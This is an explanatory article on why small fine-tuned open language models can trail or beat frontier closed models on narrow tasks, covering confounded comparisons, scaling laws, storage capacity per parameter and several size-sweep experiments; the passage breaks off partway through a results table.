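# Why small fine-tuned open models can trail frontier closed models on narrow tasks: model size, training choices and the limits of the comparison

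## The comparison and the causes it mixes together

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. Repeating that step produces an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, release their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine the output. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and train it further, though its training data may be secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through products and a paid programming interface (API). These are called closed models. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time.

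A narrow task is a single well-defined job with its own test, such as sorting documents into a fixed list of labels. One way to do it is to train a small open model on examples of the job. Another is to send each document, with instructions, to a frontier closed model. It is natural to expect the small model to do worse because it is small.

Small fine-tuned models quite often beat frontier closed models on narrow tasks. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tuned a half-billion-parameter model to label how the people and places in a text relate to each other. It scored 0.83 out of 1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.69. But on the ticket-machine test in Hendriks's *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a tuned 4-billion-parameter model had a lower overall score than both versions of GPT-5.6.

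A broader comparison agrees with the first result. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the predictor in each of 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, a closed model that returns a probability for every answer on a list. Jev got instructions but no training on the tasks. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the task's own labels. Jev is a specialized product, not a frontier general model, so these results are weak evidence about the best systems. Still, the useful question is when small tuned models trail and why.

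### From parameters to a finished model

A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, also called parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only some of its blocks of weights, so it has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and a smaller one with 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active count determines most of the computing work per token. Neither count reliably predicts quality by itself. In Hendriks's test, an untuned Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active, finished one place ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

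Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and keeps adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for its smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger one. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

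Post-training is everything the developer does after that. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It trained each specialist on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which a system scores the model's answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek then trained one model on the outputs of all the specialists, a technique called distillation. Closed developers publish very little about either stage.

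Fine-tuning takes a finished model and continues its training on examples of one task or field. Each example pairs an input with the wanted output, and training shifts the weights so that this output becomes more probable. The user can let every weight change, or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which costs much less. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Where the original model has a matrix of weights W, the tuned model uses

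W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 16 numbers wide (their "rank"), together they hold about 131,000, which is 128 times fewer. For most narrow tasks, this isn't a severe restriction. In the experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the added weights could hold.

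### How each side gets to the test

Hendriks's project is an example of the tuning route. The test has 955 cases in which a model runs a metro ticket machine. The model looks up routes and fares, deals with closures, and produces a screen for the passenger. Before any training, Hendriks reserved 238 cases for the final test. Untuned Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters served as teachers and solved cases from the remaining 717. Hendriks kept 600 of their solutions, each scoring at least 90 percent on the part of the score that a program can check. Hendriks then trained Qwen models of four sizes, from 2B to 27B, on three passes through those examples, using a LoRA variant that stores the frozen weights in compressed form. Training took 27 minutes for the smallest model and 103 minutes for the largest.

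The closed model usually gets only a prompt. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a study of models that ask users clarifying questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and six other untuned models received the same system message with the rules of the task and, for each test item, a user message with the conversation and any retrieved documents. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) gave its closed models a little more help, testing each one with instructions only (zero-shot), with five worked examples, and with a request to reason briefly first. A program then extracted the answers, and any it could not parse counted as wrong.

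Customers increasingly can't fine-tune closed models. OpenAI stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from new customers in May 2026 and will stop taking them from existing ones on January 6, 2027. Google Cloud is the exception, letting customers tune some of its Gemini models. The typical comparison is therefore between an open model fine-tuned on hundreds or thousands of answers and a closed model given a page of instructions.

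### What could cause a gap

When the two scores differ, any of these could be responsible, alone or together:

- Size, in total or active parameters.
- Architecture, meaning how the layers of the model work and connect, including whether it is dense or MoE.
- Pretraining data: how much, how good, and from which fields and languages. This includes contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text.
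- Post-training by the developer.
- The task examples the model received, whether through fine-tuning or in the prompt.
- Conditions at test time, such as the wording of the prompt, access to tools like search or a calculator, and how much reasoning the model produces before it answers.

The first four causes are present in the model before anyone gives it the task, and they are hard to separate. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much researchers must hold constant to attribute a difference to architecture alone. Within each model size, the compared models share the training tokens and their order, the random seed, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the network's depth and width, and the evaluation. They are also tested before post-training, which could introduce other differences. Someone comparing an open model with a closed one controls little on that list besides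 the evaluation.

Task examples probably help the small model more than any other factor does. Among other things, they teach it how the annotators apply labels. In one hate-speech dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan used, the human annotators labeled 150 test posts "Incitement to Violence", while Jev gave that label to 85. The annotators also used the label for posts promoting hate groups, which its name does not suggest. Šuppa and Kopčan named unstated conventions like this as the main cause on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short.

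The paper's own check supports this only in part. Writing the conventions into the question raised the score by 2.5 points, while questions optimized by a search on labeled examples raised it by 14.4. Whatever the examples teach, fairly few were needed, and LoRA tuning of an open 27B Qwen model on 500 of them closed a median 97 percent of the gap between the prompted Jev and the published methods.

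Output format also affects scores. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), GPT-5 lost points by inventing category names outside the 51 allowed. These errors are real failures at the task, but they are hardly any evidence about the model's general ability.

Test conditions can change a score as much as a new model generation might. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tests how well models label the ways scientific papers misrepresent their sources. Turning on reasoning mode raised scores by an average of 6.5 points out of 100 across seven models, though one of the seven did not follow the pattern. Hendriks raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 2.73 points just by moving its reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting.

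The choice of test set can even change which model scores higher. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to flag unsafe prompts. These models beat an untuned 8-billion-parameter model on data resembling their training set but did worse than it on two of three outside datasets.

The fine-tuning examples favor the tuned model, while size, pretraining and post-training will mostly favor the frontier one. A small model that wins narrowly may still have been at a large disadvantage because of its size, which the examples more than made up for, and one that loses narrowly may have had too few examples.

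A comparison is confounded when two possible causes vary together, so it can't show which one made the difference. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticized papers that propose many changes at once without ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one change at a time, when sometimes a single change is responsible for the whole gain. Alderete and colleagues describe a recent comparison of safety classifiers in which the models differed in architecture, scale, training data, tuning method and output format.

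### Two observed scores and two missing ones

In an invented example, a tuned 8B model scores 78 on a task and a closed model, presumably much larger, scores 88 on the same test. If "training" covers everything apart from size (architecture, pretraining data, post-training and task examples), the two sizes and two kinds of training can be combined in four ways, and only two of those combinations have a score.

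| | Publicly available training | Closed developer's training |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model | 78 | unknown |
| Large model | unknown | 88 |

The 8B model scored 78 and the closed model scored 88. If the 8B model would have scored 86 with the closed developer's training, then training explains 8 of the 10 points and size explains 2. If it would have scored only 79, training explains 1 point and size explains 9. Someone with an 8B model should look for better data and training methods in the first case and get a bigger model in the second. The observed scores fit both explanations equally well, and running the same test on more items would only make those scores more precise.

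The other empty cell matters as well, because size and training may not simply add up. Suppose each missing score is 80. Starting from the small model and improving its training first gives 2 points for training and then 8 for size. Starting with size gives 2 points for size and then 8 for training. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Better training is worth 2 points to the small model and 8 to the large one, so there is no single correct share to hand out. The two ways of counting agree only when

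(large, closed training) − (large, public training) = (small, closed training) − (small, public training)

and checking that takes all four scores.

Outsiders cannot easily fill in the table. Filling the top right cell requires a small model trained with the closed developer's data and methods, which are secret. OpenAI sells smaller relatives of its main models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, and these may come close to that. But as Hendriks points out, OpenAI does not reveal comparable active parameter counts, and nobody outside the company knows whether the small versions had the same training. Large open-weight models like DeepSeek's come near the bottom left cell, but they were trained with their own developer's data and methods, some of which are also unpublished.

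Nikolić (2026) makes this point about size in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*. If nobody knows how many parameters a closed model has, nobody can hold size fixed, and its lead over an open model could come from better algorithms, better data or simply far more parameters. The paper estimates a minimum size from how well a model continues famous texts. This would help only partly, because a parameter count shows how far apart the two rows of the table are but doesn't supply the two missing scores.

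Some of the evidence on those missing scores comes from theory about how size limits a model, experiments that vary only size or only training, and direct tests of tuned small models against frontier ones. Less direct evidence comes from statistics over many models and attempts to infer what closed developers do not publish.

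## What theory says a model's size limits

Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss. For each token in a text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token when predicting what came next, then average the results over the whole text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent for the right token.

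A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the model's size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 training runs. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

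L is the loss, N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (A and B have nothing to do with the LoRA matrices.)

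Increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and increasing the amount of training text tenfold divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The larger the term was to begin with, the more this reduces the loss.

The published constants are flawed because the original fitting program stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding made them worse. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colors of a published plot, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies both sets of constants to an 8B model and a model ten times its size.

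| Model and training text | Size term (published) | Data term (published) | Loss (published) | Loss (refitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 1 trillion tokens | 0.175 | 0.179 | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| 80B, 1 trillion tokens | 0.080 | 0.179 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| 8B, 10 trillion tokens | 0.175 | 0.094 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 80B, 10 trillion tokens | 0.080 | 0.094 | 1.86 | 1.93 |

Making a model ten times larger lowers the loss by about 0.095 with either set of constants, which raises the typical probability of the right token by about a tenth. The reduction from ten times more training text is much less certain, at 0.085 with the published constants and 0.048 with the refitted ones.

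### When the smaller model wins

The computation needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D, so with a fixed amount of computation a larger model must be trained on less text. Before 2022, most developers used their growing computing budgets to build larger models and kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

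With the published constants, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's size term is 0.03 higher because it is the smaller model, but its data term is 0.09 lower, so its predicted loss is lower (1.94 against 1.99). As predicted, Chinchilla did better in tests. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. It also did better on trivia questions answered from memory, with 73.2 percent against 63.6 on one test. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix.

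A small model can beat a large one if the large one is badly undertrained. Undertraining is unlikely to explain many wins over today's frontier models, though, and small open models are now trained on plenty of text too. Hoffmann's models did best at about 20 tokens per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the 20-to-1 ratio only minimizes the loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers go far past it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

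For that 8B model, the size term is 0.175 and the data term is 0.084 (0.173 and 0.032 with the refitted constants), so most of its avoidable loss now comes from its size. By the published constants, unlimited text would lower its loss only to 1.86, which an 80B model reaches with just under 10 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the 80B model needs only about 730 billion tokens to match the 8B model's limit. These numbers extrapolate the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. They also assume more text of the same kind, and better text would change the constants.

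### How many facts fit in the weights

The loss averages over every kind of text. Other researchers have measured, in bits, how much specific information the weights can hold. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li did this in a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series with the architecture comparison described earlier. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies of them. Because the facts were random, the researchers could count the bits exactly. A birth date with 67,200 possible values contains about 16 bits, and the five facts together contain about 47. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no bits because the employer determined the city.

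After enough training, models of every size stored about 2 bits of usable knowledge per parameter, meaning they could answer questions about a person and not just recite the biography.

Morris and colleagues used random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns, so a model can only predict them by storing them. They trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the amount stored stopped growing, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar experiment on very small models, so the limit depends on the setup.

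At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, of facts. A hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters could hold at most 700 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the limits are 3.6 gigabytes and 1.26 terabytes, and at 0.8 bits they are 0.8 and 280 gigabytes. The larger model's limit is 350 times as high in every case, so the disagreement about bits per parameter hardly matters for comparing two models.

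Allen-Zhu and Li offer a rough guess that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks total about 20 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7B model. If that is about right, an 8B model, which could hold about two gigabytes, has room for most of what a well-read person would consider general knowledge. The shortage begins with rarer facts, such as the details of minor companies, obscure papers or unusual drug interactions.

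Real models probably store much less than the limit set by their size, and how much less depends on their pretraining data. The 2-bit figure required the training text to present each fact about 1,000 times, and it fell to 1 bit with 100 presentations. Compressing the finished weights to 4 bits each, a common way to run models on cheap hardware, cut the 2-bit figure to 0.7. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, models stored 20 times fewer useful facts at 100 presentations, though only 1.3 times fewer at 1,000. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

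A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count is a better guide to how much it can store than the number of parameters it uses per token. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token, but their storage capacity was just 1.3 times lower than that of dense models with the same total.

### Skills compress, arbitrary facts do not

An 8B model from 2026 is much better than an 8B model from 2023, so size alone doesn't determine a model's ability. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how quickly models of a given size improve.

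They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3. To find effective sizes, the researchers trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their losses on the test answers. They then used larger open models to relate loss to score.

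Across 29 open models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the highest density (capability relative to parameter count) doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the work puts it at about 3.5 months. At that rate, density would grow roughly 11-fold in a year, so the best 8B model would match an 86B model that had been the best for its size a year earlier. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out four months after Mistral-7B and matched or beat it with about a third of the parameters.

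The reference models in this measurement all had fewer than a billion parameters, so effective sizes in the tens of billions rest on a long extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues also note that the growth rate changes with the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Popular benchmarks may leak into newer training data, which would make density appear to grow faster than it does. The trend follows the best model at each date, so an ordinary small model will be behind it.

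In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) accepts the trend for skills such as reasoning, parsing and following instructions, but argues that it can't hold for arbitrary facts. A skill is a procedure that applies to many inputs, and better training can find a shorter way to encode it. No procedure gives the year a particular club was founded. General knowledge might narrow the year to about 500 possibilities, but the model still has to store the remaining 9 bits. Li divides the parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language itself. Better training can shrink the last two and so leave more room for facts, but the facts take up as much space as before. Li also reports that open models of a given size have not become better at recalling obscure facts over time.

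The Densing Law includes MMLU, which tests a good deal of knowledge, among its five benchmarks, and small models improved on that too. The storage experiments suggest an explanation for this apparent conflict with Li's argument. Exam facts are common, and a small model has room for them. Cleaner text and more repetition would help it store facts that an earlier model of the same size had room for but missed. This should work for common knowledge until the weights are full, although nobody knows exactly how full a typical 8B model's weights are.

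### What fine-tuning changes

The scaling laws discussed so far describe pretraining, but the small models in these comparisons have also been fine-tuned on a task. The main studies of scaling laws for fine-tuning report early results on small models, mostly in translation and summarization.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained their own models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on up to 25 million examples. They fitted

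L = A / (X^α · F^β) + E

where F is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining text. The table converts their exponents into the share of the reducible error (everything above E) that a tenfold increase removes.

| Task and method | 10× model size | 10× pretraining text | 10× fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation, all weights | 70% | 38% | 29% |
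| English–German translation, LoRA | 56% | 34% | 17% |
| English–Chinese translation, all weights | 54% | 32% | 28% |
| English–Chinese translation, LoRA | 51% | 34% | 6% |
| Summarization, all weights | 42% | 22% | 18% |
| Summarization, LoRA | 22% | 15% | 7% |

Model size had the largest exponent in every row of the table. In English–German translation, when all weights were trained, a model one-tenth the size would need nearly 3,000 times as many examples to match the larger one. Making LoRA's added matrices wider barely helped. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted the size exponents to only four model sizes, and their formula clearly mispredicted the 16B English–Chinese model's results, partly because that model's pretraining had gone badly. They also warn that more open-ended tasks may behave differently.

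Their formula has a more basic limitation for comparing a tuned model with an untuned one. With zero fine-tuning examples, it gives an infinite loss. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, repair this by adding a term for what the model already learned in pretraining:

L(F) = B / (P + F^β) + E

P is the "pre-learned data size", the amount of task data that pretraining was equivalent to. E is the loss the model would reach with unlimited examples. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on subsets of 200 to 1.6 million examples. Their formula had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older one. It also explains why the first few hundred examples sometimes barely reduce the loss, because extra examples hardly change the denominator while F^β is small compared with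 P.

This formula suits the comparison between a tuned open model and a prompted closed one. As an invented example, suppose both models have the same B and E, β is 0.5, and P is 10 for the small open model and 40 for the large closed one. The closed model receives no training examples, so its denominator stays at 40. The small model reaches 40 when F^0.5 is 30, which takes 900 examples, so with 1,000 examples it does better than the closed model. If the closed model could train on the same 1,000 examples, its denominator would rise to about 72 and it would be well ahead again. If the small model also has a higher E, which a real size limit would cause, it needs more than 900 examples to catch up, and possibly no number is enough.

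Lin and colleagues found that a model's size was a poor predictor of its performance after fine-tuning. Their 30 models came from many organizations, with different architectures, pretraining text and post-training, while Zhang and colleagues' models within each language pair differed in size and shared nearly everything else. This difference may explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. The most likely reading is that size helps when other things are equal, but that the models people can download differ so much in other ways that its effect is often hidden.

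A model's performance on a narrow task depends partly on how well its pretraining text matches that task. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, kept the model at 3 billion parameters and varied the languages in its pretraining text. A model pretrained on a mix of English and French improved steadily at English–French translation as the amount of pretraining text grew, while a model pretrained only on English sometimes got worse. When the translation dataset was already large, pretraining brought little or no gain. A small model can therefore make up for some of what it lacks in size if it is pretrained on the right kind of text or fine-tuned on a very large dataset.

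### Why a loss is not a score

The same experiment shows the main weakness of all these laws. The English-only model's loss kept falling smoothly while its translation scores moved up and down, so someone looking only at the loss would have thought the extra English text was helping.

A model's pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to its score on a labeling task. The loss averages over all the tokens in a huge mixture of text, while the task depends on a handful of tokens, so a model can lower its loss by getting better at easy text that has nothing to do with the task. The relation between loss and score also isn't a straight line. Xiao and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve because scores are bounded between random guessing and the maximum. Most of their small reference models scored no better than random guessing, even though their losses differed. A large improvement in loss barely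 changes the score on the flat parts of such a curve, but a small one can add many points on the steep part.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has only one N, but an MoE model has both a total and an active parameter count. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the size term is 0.03 if N is the total count and 0.09 if N is the active count. The formula also omits post-training, which may matter a great deal to a closed model's score. So scaling laws can't predict that an 8B model will trail a frontier model by 5 points on some task. They are more useful for predicting which kinds of task should depend most on size.

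### Where size should matter most

Theory most clearly predicts that small models should trail on tasks that need many stored facts. Suppose a task asks which of two drugs is riskier for a given patient, and the input doesn't include the relevant facts. Fine-tuning on a thousand cases teaches the model the form of the answer and the facts in those cases, but not facts about other drugs. If the small model never stored those facts, more practice with the format won't supply them. On such tasks, the score should rise with total parameter count even between models with the same training. Fine-tuning on task examples should close little of the gap between small and large models, while putting the facts in the input should close most of it.

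Learning a fixed format or label scheme should depend least on model size. Suppose the rules for a set of labels fill a 10,000-word manual. At a generous 20 bits per word, the manual contains 200,000 bits, which would fill 100,000 parameters at 2 bits each. A single pair of the LoRA matrices described earlier has more parameters than that, and a half-billion-parameter model has 5,000 times as many as the manual needs. The model also has to read well enough to apply the rules, but reading is a skill, and skills can be compressed into relatively few parameters. Once a model is large enough to understand the documents, extra parameters should add little, and the training examples should matter much more.

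Long chains of inference should also favor large models, though the case is weaker. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82 percent of the time, while one that is right 95 percent of the time per step does so 36 percent of the time. A small difference in reliability, which extra parameters might provide, therefore becomes a large difference in the final score. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, so a model that checks its work will do better.

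The Chinchilla results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Gopher, which is four times larger than Chinchilla but was trained on much less text, outperformed it on only 8 of 119 tasks in two large test collections. Those eight included college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments, but also detecting dark humor. With so few exceptions, some are probably due to chance.

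The Densing Law suggests the opposite, since it includes reasoning among the skills that smaller models keep acquiring. Both claims can be true, because a larger model may make fewer mistakes per step than a smaller one with the same training at any given date, while a newer small model overtakes an older large one. If so, comparing large and small models from the same family and date should show a gap that widens as the chains get longer. If the gap is the same for short and long chains, compounding errors are not the reason that small models trail.

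## Experiments that vary size and architecture

A size sweep directly tests the theory's predictions about which tasks depend on size. A researcher trains several sizes of one model family, meaning models that one developer released under one name, on the same task examples and scores them on the same test. If the models differ only in parameter count, any gap beyond chance comes from size. No sweep includes a closed developer's training, so the result shows only how much size helps under one publicly available training recipe.

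### Mathematics, where size keeps helping

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning on the same set of more than 50,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained both the base models, which have only had pretraining, and the instruct models, which have also had Alibaba's own post-training. They ran every setup three times and tested on 500 held-out problems.

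| Model size | Problems solved, from base model | Problems solved, from instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| 1.5B | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| 3B | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| 7B | 33.8% | 38.0% |
| 14B | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| 32B | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| 72B | 60.7% | 61.7% |

Increasing model size from 7B to 32B added about 20 points, while starting from an instruct model added at most 5 at any size. The benefit of going from 32B to 72B is less certain, because the instruct models gained only 2.7 points and, with 500 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way (somewhat less for comparisons, because every model was tested on the same problems).

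Tan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the learning curves:

log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, D is the number of training problems, and N is the model's size. E(N) depends on how good the model was before training, and k(N) is how fast it learns. The fit to the base models up to 32B gave K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion. With these values, ten times more training problems removes about 1 percent of the 0.5B model's errors, 10 percent of the 7B model's and 26 percent of the 72B model's. A larger model starts ahead and also learns more from each example. But k(N) levels off as models grow, and even an infinitely large model would lose only 31 percent of its errors with ten times more training problems.

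This suggests that, at least in mathematics, more task examples won't make up for a small model's size. Meta's Llama 3 models between 1B and 70B parameters produced the same shape of curve. The mathematics training hardly helped with programming or graduate-level science questions, and some of the models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Bug reports, where size stops helping early

In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) trained models to label bug reports for the Eclipse programming tool with one of four severity levels. They fine-tuned two large language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 16,000 reports. They also fine-tuned CodeBERT, an encoder with 125 million parameters, on the same reports. An encoder reads a whole text at once and passes the result to a small classifier, which picks a label instead of writing one out. For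 comparison, they trained much simpler classifiers that use only weighted counts of words and short phrases.

All models then labeled the same 2,000 test reports. Their scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four severity levels. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers it finds) into one score from 0 to 1.

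| Model | Learned weights | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions only | 8.1 billion | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions only | 7.7 billion | 0.321 |
| Best word-count classifier | about 80,000 | 0.489 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 7.7 billion | 0.485 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 125 million | 0.518 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 8.1 billion | 0.526 |

The tuned Llama model has 65 times as many parameters as CodeBERT and scored 0.007 higher. Kanatov and colleagues resampled the test reports and estimated that the true difference is between −0.017 and +0.032, so the results don't show which model is better. Only one of the two models was right on 654 reports, Llama on 336 of them and CodeBERT on 318. Llama also took 27 times as long per report on the same laptop. Even compared with a model of about 80,000 weights, Llama, with 8 billion, scored only 0.037 higher.

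Unreliable labels are probably part of the explanation. An earlier study cited by Kanatov and colleagues looked at duplicate bug reports in Eclipse and two other projects, and found that about half had different severities even though they described the same problem. If people disagree that often, even a perfect reader would score well below 1, and all the tuned models may already be fairly close to that ceiling. Christou and Tsoumakas also found only a small effect of size when they tuned models to label relations.

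However, this experiment doesn't isolate size very well. CodeBERT differs from Llama in architecture and pretraining text, and the researchers trained all of its weights but only added LoRA matrices to a compressed Llama. They also trained Llama to predict every token in a bug report, although only the last six or seven tokens were the answer. With a better recipe, Llama's extra parameters might have improved its results. Qwen's results are another reason for caution. It was trained with the same recipe as Llama but scored 0.041 lower and made very different mistakes, finding 69 percent of the critical bugs while Llama found only 36 percent. The researchers trained each model once, so we don't know whether a second run would have given the same result.

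The test also contained equal numbers of bug reports at each severity level, whereas real reports are unevenly distributed. When Kanatov and colleagues reweighted the results to match the actual mix, Llama led CodeBERT by 0.055. That estimate assumes each model would make the same kinds of errors on a realistic mix, which nobody has tested.

### Medical interviews, where the middle size won

In the third sweep, the largest model did not score highest. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models interview a patient before a doctor's appointment. The model gets the patient's age, sex, height, weight and main complaint, then asks five multiple-choice questions. A program based on GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, using one of 520 written profiles that cover 26 diseases. Two scores count how many points from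 clinical guidelines the interview covered, and two others measure how often a separate model could diagnose the disease from the answers.

Seo and colleagues used LoRA to tune Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 3,000 practice dialogues written by language models and reviewed by clinicians. Before tuning, the rate of correct first diagnoses rose with size, but on the other three scores the 32B model was the worst and the 72B model the best. Tuning improved the 32B model the most and made it the best overall. The tuned 7B and 32B models matched or beat GPT-4.1, the strongest closed model in the comparison, while the 72B model got slightly worse on one of the diagnosis scores.

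The researchers suspect that 3,000 dialogues were too few for the 72B model. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the mathematics experiments, in which larger models learned more from the same examples. In Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, larger models also did better with equal data. Unsuitable training settings for the largest model seem at least as likely. Training the 72B model on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 dialogues would help to decide between the two explanations, because if it lacked data, its score should still be rising at 3,000.

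The differences may also be partly noise, since a diagnosis rate near 75 percent on 520 profiles has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. The safest conclusion is that a 7B model was already large enough to match GPT-4.1 on this task, and that going from 32B to 72B brought no visible benefit.

### What size changes without task training

In *When Does Bigger Help?*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026) ran a broader sweep without fine-tuning, testing 13 models on building ontologies, which are formal catalogs of a field's concepts and the relations between them. The tasks included term typing, where the model assigns a term to the right class, and taxonomy discovery, where it decides whether one concept is a kind of another. All models had the same prompts and settings, and for each question a search program gave them the same ten most similar entries from the ontology.

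The table shows some of the results for MatWerk, a materials science ontology. Its term-typing test has only 29 terms. The numbers of answers were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Answers given for 29 terms | Correct answers | Term typing F1 | Taxonomy F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 203 | 29 | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 126 | 28 | 36.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 57 | 25 | 58.1 | 12.1 |
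| Qwen3.5 122B (MoE, 10B active) | 113 | 28 | 39.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 113 | 26 | 36.6 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34 | 24 | 76.2 | 36.8 |

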